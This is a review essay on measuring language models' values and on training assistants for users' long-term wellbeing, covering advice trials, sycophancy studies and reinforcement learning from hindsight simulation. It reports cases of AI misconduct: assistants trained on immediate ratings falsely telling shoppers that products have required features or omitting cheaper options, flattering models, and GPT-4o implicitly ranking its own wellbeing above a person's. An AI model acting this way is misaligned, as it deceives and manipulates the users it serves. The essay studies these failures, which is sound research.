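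"Utility Engineering" measured how models trade lives in one country for lives in another. For each country, it fitted the utility of N lives as U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The same method, applied to years of healthy life, implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

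The formula can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If the slope a is the same for both countries, the rate of exchange is

e^(gap/a),

where the gap is the difference in utility between equal numbers of lives. With a gap of 1.15, a slope of 2 gives a rate of 1.8, and a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of 10. A model that pays little attention to how many people are saved will therefore seem to value nationality enormously. Models' separate ratings of money had a similar flatness, so this is a realistic worry.

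Forcing the model to choose may also create preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale, it favoured some countries, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They note that they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two studies are not directly comparable. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tested 24 models, between 48 and 100 percent of stated preferences were "equal" or "depends" when those answers were available.

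A neutral answer might also be a polite default that hides a real tendency to favor some people over others. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country when asked directly. A better test would offer a neutral option but vary the number of people on each side, because a model that values lives equally should save two people over one wherever they live.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models choose an outcome at least as often after it is improved, as a coherent model should. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. GPT-5.4 chose each better version at least as often as the worse ones in 41 percent of cases without reasoning and 59 percent with it. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but a reward with such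 dips would sometimes penalise an assistant for making things better.

Predictions about other people can be inconsistent too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested models' judgements of what a person wants in flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms, and found that no set of dollar values, one for each option, fit all the judgements. If the person's own preferences do fit such a set, some of the judgements must be wrong.

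Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on the preferences they express. Seven newer models ranked outcomes consistently, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text, such as an essay or translation, won a competition. Judges preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome only 51 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When two prompts offered the same outcome but only one urged the model to do well, judges preferred the text written with that urging 77 percent of the time.

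This makes it less likely that GPT-4o or its successors are pursuing a hidden goal of saving some nationalities first. But it offers little protection if a developer uses the same choices as a reward. A reward model trained on forced comparisons would learn even slight preferences between nationalities, and training an assistant to maximise its score would give the assistant an incentive to act on them.

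## What happens to people who take a model's advice

Advice is a useful, if indirect, test of how well a model judges what is good for someone, because people live with the advice they take, whereas nobody had to live with GPT-5.4's choices between life stories. If a model judges well and advises accordingly, the people it advises should later report being better off. If they report no improvement, the model may have judged poorly, but they may also have ignored the advice, or the researchers may have asked too soon. An improvement would be ambiguous too, because people can feel better just from having talked a problem through.

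### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, ran a trial that randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine groups (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each person talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight of the groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while those in the control group talked about a hobby or interest.

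The eight advice groups differed in whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, or included personal information. In the personalised groups, GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to 16 questions about the problem. A second model screened every reply and replaced any it classed as harmful.

About 95 percent of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also made plenty of suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of the hobby group said they had followed them. Personalisation raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and the other instructions made no clear difference. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent said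 they had followed the advice. Participants reported for themselves whether they had followed advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the differences below are roughly in standard deviations. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets.

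| Difference in the change in wellbeing | Just after the talk | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobby talk | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice compared with hobby talk | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed personal advice compared with did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed hobby advice compared with did not | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

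Talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse than talking about a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. At the follow-up, personalised advice did 0.05 better than impersonal advice, but no better than talking about a hobby. Between 6 and 8 percent of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear differences between the groups.

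People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but the difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies. The researchers could not randomly assign anyone to follow advice. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to take a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later.

### How much the null result rules out

The confidence interval at follow-up excludes any advantage over hobby talk larger than about 0.04 standard deviations, but even good advice about a serious decision may not achieve much more. By the German estimates, the woman with the job offer would gain 0.13 points of life satisfaction, or only 0.07 standard deviations, by avoiding the hour-long drive. Few participants can have faced a decision that large, and hardly any could have felt its full effects within three weeks.

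The control group also makes a benefit harder to detect, because most of its members followed advice too. Suppose following advice on any subject raises wellbeing by 0.11. The personal-advice groups had 16 percentage points more followers, so their average advantage would be 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which the trial could not distinguish from zero. Now suppose the benefit comes only from following personal advice. The advantage would then be 0.756 × 0.11, or about 0.08, well outside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's personal advice was not much more valuable than its hobby advice, but both could have helped a little.

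Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one. It also had no human advisers for comparison, and one 20-minute talk with a friend or a careers counsellor might also have had no measurable effect on wellbeing three weeks later. The trial tested a single session with a model from May 2024 that had not been trained or instructed to choose its advice based on estimated welfare.

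Researchers have compared written advice from models and people, but only by asking third parties to judge it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline. They asked professionals with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to rank replies without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked above the replies that Reddit users had voted best, and the gap was wider when the professionals judged likely long-term benefit. Nobody followed up the people who had asked for help, so these rankings are onlookers' forecasts, like the ETHICS labels.

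### Six weeks with a wellbeing app

A trial of a purpose-built app had more encouraging results. In autumn 2024, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to either get access to an app called Flourish or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how the user feels, discusses it with them, and suggests activities such as journaling, complimenting someone or going for a walk. Students with access used the app about three and a half days a week on average.

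After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by 0.33 standard deviations. Changes in loneliness, belonging and resilience were also more favorable in the app group. Mindfulness and general psychological wellbeing stayed steady in the app group but declined in the other group. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

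Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts of interest. Six outcomes had trends over time that differed significantly between the groups, each with a p-value between 0.02 and 0.04. A strict correction for testing a dozen outcomes would leave none of them significant.

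The two trials do not necessarily conflict. The students used the app regularly for six weeks instead of for one session, and they were compared with a waiting list, which is much easier to outperform than a pleasant conversation. Students on the list knew they were not getting the app, and those who had it may have expected to feel better. Even if the benefit is real, it is weak evidence that a model can judge what is good for a particular person. Walks and compliments help many people, so an app could do some good just by reminding everyone of them.

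### Answers people like

RLHF relies on people's approval of an answer, but people can approve of flattery that doesn't benefit them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

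On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality and were more inclined to use it again. Two experiments with imaginary conflicts showed the same pattern. A reward model trained on the quality ratings would therefore rank endorsement above disapproval, while one trained on willingness to repair the relationship would rank them the other way round, so rescaling the scores could not reconcile the two.

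However, people who are more willing to apologise are not necessarily better off. Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imaginary conflicts, but nobody established who was at fault in the real ones, so some people may have been better off not apologising. The experiments also had no neutral model, so part of the difference could come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been.

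In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model and followed people for longer. Their main experiment had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. Some used a flattering version, and others used one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. People found the flattering version more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and were more determined to act on its advice.

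None of this improved people's general mood. The flattered group also ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 rather than 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations lower). They spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family seemed less understanding compared with a chatbot that always seemed understanding. Both groups felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the flattered group. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary that gap independently. They also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

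Users' mood straight after a conversation would be a poor replacement for their approval as a training target. Participants in the British trial felt better after chatting about hobbies than after discussing a problem, and those in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment felt better after being flattered. An assistant trained to maximise immediate mood might learn to change the subject and flatter users. These tactics should do less to raise ratings collected after people have lived with the consequences, which is the reason for training on later outcomes.

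Letting people choose a model may not solve the problem either. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried three unlabeled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Anyone proposing an optional wellbeing mode would have to account for this preference.

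### What the adviser knows about the user

The same answer can help one person and harm another. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model how to get in shape for a big event. The model's suggestion to exercise and eat slightly less is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

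To measure how much such facts matter, Kempermann and colleagues collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one. GPT-5's health advice scored 5.1 without a profile. With a profile, the same advice scored 5.4 for users with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high. Scores for the most vulnerable users dropped by about two points for all three models, on both subjects.

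Scores for the least vulnerable users rose slightly, so the judge was not marking down every answer that came with a profile. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because the researchers did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. They also asked the professionals to think of risks from unsafe advice when writing the profiles. The two-point drop therefore applies to people for whom standard advice is especially risky, and does not show how common such people are.

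Kempermann and colleagues found that adding relevant facts to users' questions did not fully close the gap, whether they added the facts people said they would disclose or those professionals considered important. A reward model given only the question and the answer would also lack relevant facts about the user, and training on its scores would push an assistant towards advice that suits the average user.

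Giving a model more information has had mixed effects on whether people listen to its advice. In the British trial, it made them slightly more likely to follow the advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. After the first session, people with a personalised model were about 0.4 standard deviations less receptive to its advice than people with an ordinary one, though the gap later narrowed.

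Information about the user cannot fully explain this resistance. One personalised version drew on earlier conversations, but people resisted its advice even on the first day, when there were none. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's instructions on how to personalise may have put people off.

### Lifetimes in a simulation

Some advice takes decades to show its full effect, far longer than any of these trials lasted. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore used a simulation. They asked about 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, the program picked a request from a survey respondent in similar circumstances, put in the simulated person's own figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. Another model converted the reply into dollar amounts. For example,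 the advice for a 22-year-old earning $29,480 was to spend $22,847 and save $6,633. The program then drew random changes in pay, employment and share prices, and went on to the next year.

Choukhmane and colleagues judge the simulated lives by life cycle theory, which economists use to work out how people should spread their spending over a lifetime. Leaving aside the chance of dying early, the theory scores a life as the sum over all years t of

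δ^t × c_t^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c_t is spending in year t, δ is the weight of each year relative to the one before, and γ shows how strongly the person dislikes uneven or risky spending.

Following GPT-5.2's advice would bring most respondents closer to the theory's broad recommendations. A third of respondents owned no shares, and at every age more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings. In the simulation, nearly everyone invested in shares and had substantial savings by 30.

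The details fit the theory less well. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that a δ of 1.044 and a γ of 5.2 best explain the advice on saving and investing. With that δ, a year's spending three decades from now counts 1.044^30, or 3.6, times as much as the same spending today. Few people are that patient, so the advice probably has them save too much. With that γ, halving someone's spending makes an extra dollar 2^5.2, or about 37, times as valuable to them. Yet simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a detailed one that mentioned the theory, δ fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss.

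Simulated people who used requests written by women had 4.1 percent less wealth at 60 than those who used requests written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added a statement of gender to requests that did not mention it. About a third of the difference in recommended shares came from GPT-5.2 answering the same question differently for men and women, and the rest came from differences in what men and women had written. Holding fewer shares also reduces risk, so less wealth does not have to mean less welfare, but a stated gender alone is a poor reason to recommend fewer shares.

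The simulation assumes that people follow the advice every year of their lives, and it measures the results only by what they spend. It could estimate what the distant job's higher salary would be worth to the woman by retirement, but it would not count the drive.

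## Training on simulated hindsight

Choukhmane and colleagues used simulated lifetimes to judge a finished model's advice. A developer could also simulate the consequences of advice during training and reward an assistant for answers that turn out well in the simulation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and tests it mainly on shopping assistants. The reward then depends partly on a model's estimate of what an answer will lead to.

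In ordinary RLHF, people usually rate an answer right after reading it. Researchers call this foresight feedback, because the rating depends on the person's forecast of what will happen if they take the advice. That forecast is based partly on what the assistant has just told them, so an assistant can earn higher ratings either by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic about bad advice.

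Hindsight feedback, which people give once they know the consequences, makes the second way much harder. An early version of *RLHS* proposed delaying people's ratings, but delayed ratings take a long time to collect, and some people would have to live with the results of bad advice. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for people's wellbeing, notes that when outcomes come late and are hard to observe, training relies on whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead of waiting for them.

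### A television that lacks the right screen

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three, at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, and none of them is 8K. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the two cheaper ones were 8K, and the customer bought the cheapest. An assistant trained with simulated hindsight told the customer that none of the three was 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

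Liang and colleagues score the result as +1 if the customer buys a product with the required feature, −1 if the product lacks it and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Suppose the customer is 90 percent sure that the first assistant is telling the truth. Before the television arrives, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, while the honest conversation, which ended without a purchase, is worth 0. After the television arrives and lacks the feature, the purchase is worth −1.

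Suppose the customer compares the two assistants and prefers the misleading one with probability σ(d), where d is its value minus the honest one's and σ is the same function as in the ETHICS training. This probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69 before delivery and σ(−1) = 0.27 after it. A reward model fitted to many such choices would score the false claim 0.8 higher than the honest answer if the choices were made before delivery, and 1 lower if they were made after it.

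The paper's definitions generalise this example. A conversation ends at time k, after which the user takes actions a_t while the world passes through states s_t. How good each moment is for a user with preferences θ is r(s_t, a_t; θ). The user's utility is

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later moments less weight, and N is how far ahead the calculation looks. Many futures can follow from the same state, so EU(s, z) is the average of U over those futures. Here z is the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what the assistant has led them to believe. It affects EU because it affects what the user does next.

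The two kinds of feedback correspond to two averages:

- foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)
- expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the simulator's estimate, P(s | w)

In the second average, w is the information given to the simulator, which need not include the conversation. The user's state of mind affects both averages, since a misled customer still buys the wrong television. But it determines how good that television seems only in the foresight value.

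The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to help. If it gave the television a 30 percent chance of being 8K, the purchase would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the honest answer would still score higher. At 60 percent, the purchase would be worth +0.2, and training would reward the false claim.

### How the training works

Each product in the shopping task has eight features besides its price. The assistant usually knows all of them, while the customer sees at most the prices. One round of training data takes five steps:

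1. A simulated customer, played by the language model Llama 3.1 70B, asks the assistant about a required feature, and the assistant answers.
2. The customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as the simulator supplies the consequence, such as whether the product has the feature.
4. The customer, who has dealt with two shops' assistants in this way, says which one gave more satisfactory service.
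5. The researchers train the assistant to give answers like the preferred one.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other assistants on the same customer's choices without the third step. They call this version RLHF, although its ratings also came from a language model. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two assistants, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are small by today's standards, and tested the trained assistants on 1,200 new shopping scenarios.

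They used two main training methods. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the assistant keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. With DPO (direct preference optimisation), there is no separate reward model, and training directly makes the preferred answer in each stored pair more likely. These are the results for Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Stated satisfaction | True utility |
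|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect, but the customers would have been better off not shopping. Only a bad purchase scores below zero, and none scores below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of them bought something unsuitable. As training went on, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Simulated hindsight made utility positive and brought satisfaction closer to it. In the third row, the assistant's own small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but most of the benefit remained. This is the most important result for using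 the method where nobody knows the truth.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined how training on immediate ratings changed Llama 3 8B's answers about the cheapest product. The share of answers claiming that the product had the required feature rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when it lacked the feature, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the assistant had no information about the feature. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still assess the products after training, but that its claims to customers depended much less on those assessments. The paper also examined true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These were associated with a loss in the customer's utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. A filter that caught only false statements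 would therefore miss some of the most harmful answers.

In most experiments, the customer learned in hindsight only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*. In one case, a customer who could not see the prices wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. When price matters, Liang and colleagues score a suitable purchase by dividing the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid, so this one scored 770/950, or 0.81. The customer had no reason to complain, because nothing revealed that the other dishwasher was $180 cheaper. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, which gives the customer the full information, and found that it too aligned satisfaction with utility.

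The 2026 version of *RLHS* added assistants that recommend restaurants and online courses, and found that training on simulated hindsight also worked better than training on immediate ratings for these. The effects carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On a test of detecting invented facts in answers to questions, Llama 3's accuracy was 57 percent before either kind of training, 50 percent after training on immediate ratings and 58 percent after training on simulated hindsight. Such tests measure truthfulness, and a truthful assistant can still be unable to judge which job would suit someone.

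### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of Llama 3 on 200 people in the United States. Each person read an assigned requirement for a product, chose questions to ask, received answers the assistant had written in advance, and decided what to buy, if anything. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product.

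| Average result | Immediate ratings (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, even though one left people 0.59 points worse off. This is good evidence that approval ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in outcomes, and that training on a simulated customer's hindsight can help real people.

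However, the study included only ten shopping scenarios, with ten people assigned to each assistant in each scenario. The share of false answers fell from 80 percent to zero, or from eight scenarios to none. Everyone with the same assistant in the same scenario read from the same prepared answers, so the 200 participants provide less evidence about the assistants than 200 separate conversations would. Participants also didn't spend their own money or live with what they bought. The researchers told them that the television was not 8K, but they never used it and so couldn't learn from experience how much that would bother them.

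Another study tested whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, Llama 3.1 70B always preferred the same shop as the majority, and its purchases and other actions matched those of people 95 percent of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 74 percent of scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in twenty.

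### What the theorem guarantees

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ratings as people see more of the future. The proof assumes that how good each moment is stays between a minimum r_min and a maximum r_max, and that γ is below 1. It also assumes that a rater who compares two outcomes prefers the first with probability σ(β × difference in value), where a higher β means more consistent choices. If the rater sees N steps of the future, this probability lies between the two values of

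σ(β × (D ± γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ))),

where D is the true difference over the entire future. The term after ± is the largest difference that everything beyond step N could make. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a rater who sees far enough ahead chooses almost as if they could see everything.

One step of hindsight is nearly enough for a television, because the customer sees the resolution on switching it on, but the effects of a job take longer to appear. Suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.99, and a month can vary in value by at most 1 point. The entire future can then vary by at most 100 points. After a year of hindsight, up to 88 of those points still depend on later months, and after ten years up to 30 do. This is a worst case, since a job usually affects someone in similar ways from month to month, but it shows that the theorem guarantees little for slow consequences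 unless the simulation runs for many years.

The formula for the rater's choices is a bigger assumption, because it allows random mistakes but no systematic ones. A rating in hindsight is a form of remembered utility. As in the cold-water experiment, raters could favour advice that leads to a good ending, even if the year as a whole is worse.

Expectations can distort hindsight ratings too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that how people's impressions of a language model changed after they used it depended on whether it had met their expectations, not on what they had produced with it. If ratings of advice work the same way, an assistant could improve its hindsight ratings by making its predictions slightly too pessimistic. Shoppers with one fixed requirement gave the assistant little opportunity to do this, but someone asking about a new job would give it more.

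The theorem also has no term for errors in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue separately that if the simulator never sees the conversation, nothing the assistant writes can influence the simulator's errors, so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them. This is true of the assistant's wording, but the errors can still vary with the user's choices, which the assistant influences.

### From televisions to careers

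For the shopping assistants, the researchers could check every claim against a table of product features and calculate each purchase's utility with a formula. No such table or formula exists for the woman with the job offer. A simulator could describe her life a year after she accepts, but it would have to forecast how she feels about the drive, the salary and the evenings she has lost. Models make systematic errors when they estimate life satisfaction from survey profiles, and they learn from text written by people who mispredict their own feelings.

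Suppose her life satisfaction would be 7.0 in her present job and 6.9 in the new one, but the simulator overestimates the salary's effect and predicts 7.2 for the new job. She would have a 40 percent chance of accepting the new job after an honest description of the commute and an 80 percent chance after a rosy one.

| Description of the commute | Average simulated satisfaction | Average true satisfaction |
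|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.08 | 6.96 |
| Rosy | 7.16 | 6.92 |

Training would favour the rosy description. The simulator makes the same error whichever description she reads, as the method requires, but the assistant still gains by misleading her. Such an error is quite possible, since all six models in Powdthavee's study exaggerated how much life satisfaction rises with income, although the study compared different people and did not forecast what a raise would do for one person.

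Even training with a perfect simulator might not always reward honesty. A well-informed customer who needs an 8K television has no reason to buy a 4K one, so honesty leads to the best purchase. But people with accurate information about two jobs may still choose the one that makes them less happy, as some students in Benjamin and colleagues' study expected to do. If the reward measures only happiness, an assistant could get a higher reward by misleading such people than by informing them.

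The simulation can also go wrong if the simulated user doesn't act as the real one would, and models seem to be worst at imitating people who are not interested. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. He stopped each conversation at several points and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages. For customers who later paid, the simulated messages showed almost exactly the same level of interest as the real ones. Customers who never paid resisted the sale in 25.1 percent of their real messages but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones, which instead showed them considering the purchase.

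Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced its average error to a fifth, but it still overstated the interest of non-buyers relative to buyers. Training on such simulations would make pushy advice look more effective than it is. It could also reward or penalise an assistant for the consequences of decisions the real woman would never make.

The simulated rating is a third source of error. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of personalised research reports real users had liked. The models had six examples and access to the same papers and other context as the users, but did no better than always giving the more common answer. Taste matters much less in judging whether a television is 8K, so a simulated rater that is accurate about shopping may still fail on a question where two people in identical circumstances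 would disagree.

The woman can live only one of the two lives, so like the customer with the $950 dishwasher, she may never learn what she missed. An advantage of simulation over waiting for real outcomes is that the rater can compare descriptions of both lives. But this would be a joint evaluation, so it could exaggerate the importance of the salary.

### Other attempts to train on consequences

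No independent group appears to have published a replication of RLHS, but several projects have used related ideas. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores an assistant's reply by having a language model play the user for the next few turns of the conversation. This method can reward a question that annoys the user now but saves time later. The simulation ends with the conversation, so it can't show what happens when the user acts on the answer.

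Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) projected consequences much further ahead in *Beyond Reactive Safety*. In their system, a language model lists events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, with a rough likelihood, severity and time frame for each. The system identifies groups the events would affect, such as small business owners, and writes feedback from their point of view. The assistant uses this feedback to revise its answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the revised version. On three sets of safety prompts, the revised answers beat those from other methods in more than 70 percent of comparisons on average. The margin was smaller on the hardest set when GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and projected the events, with 50 to 55 percent wins and 39 to 41 percent losses.

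Nobody checked whether the projected events happened, so the results show that thinking about consequences makes answers appear safer, but they don't show that the forecasts are accurate. The system also used the forecasts mainly as warnings, and a forecast can prompt an assistant to mention a risk even if it is too vague to determine whether someone should take a job.

A simpler alternative is to keep foresight feedback but ask people which answer would help more in the longer term, instead of which they prefer. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 159 people compared advice from several models on both questions. One retrained model had a 49.5 percent chance of ranking above the original on immediate preference, but a 56.3 percent chance on expected long-term help. This suggests that people can tell the two apart to some extent, and a developer could train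 on the second judgement without any simulation. However, that judgement is still a forecast influenced by the answer, so it doesn't protect against a convincing false claim about a television.

Simulated hindsight would protect against such claims if the simulator forecasts well enough. Before using a simulator as a reward, researchers could test it on people whose later lives are already on record, such as members of the German panel who changed jobs or separated. They could give it each person's record up to the change, have it predict that person's later life satisfaction, and compare its errors with those in the person's own forecast. This would test only the simulator's forecasts, and testing an assistant trained on them would require following real users. Even then, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that so much else happens in people's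 lives that it is hard to trace a later outcome to anything a model did.

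## What happens when a welfare estimate becomes the objective

Two papers from 2026 nevertheless argue that developers should train assistants for people's long-term wellbeing. *Position* asks providers to offer at least one mode trained this way, which users could switch on for conversations about relationships, habits or hard decisions. Approval would remain the target for tasks such as coding, where people can judge an answer at once. Denton and colleagues at Google use the term *alignment myopia* for training on immediate reactions while neglecting slower effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control.

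### Signals from weeks later

*Position* proposes that researchers contact willing users days or weeks after a conversation and ask about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. They could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate assistants, and would train on the answers only after validating them.

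Such answers arrive late and in small numbers, so the paper also describes signals that are easier to collect. Its example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. Telling them the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable once, but after weeks of such replies they may have put off looking honestly at the situation. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, though researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Developers could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The method that needs the most resources is to compare whole conversations using what users later report, and prefer those that led to less regret.

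A prediction model can speed up training without changing the goal. Let V be the predicted outcome at each point in a conversation. The assistant is rewarded with the change in V after each exchange, and also with the real outcome at the end. Suppose V starts at 5.0, falls to 4.6 after an unwelcome question, rises to 5.8 once the user has thought about it, and is set to 0 when the conversation ends. The changes are −0.4, +1.2 and −5.8, which add up to −5.0. The sum is always minus the starting value, whatever the assistant writes, so the assistant can increase its total reward only by improving the real outcome. This is true even if V is inaccurate. But if the developer stops following up to measure the real outcome and rewards the final prediction instead, V's errors become part of the goal.

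A developer would have good reasons to be tempted. Denton and colleagues note that studies which follow people over time are hard to scale up, and that their results usually arrive too late to influence how a model is built. The numbers needed are also large. The effect of the woman's longer commute is about 0.07 standard deviations of life satisfaction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size between two versions of an assistant, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial would need

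2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.07² = 3,200

people using each version. A difference a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many. Even then the trial would show only which version did better, and not which of its many answers had helped.

Critics also worry that follow-ups would be biased and intrusive. *Position* replies that companies already train on engagement and retention, which affects people's lives too, and that nobody audits the effects. This is a good argument for measuring outcomes, but it does not show that the measurements would be precise enough to train on.

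### Why a useful score can be a bad target

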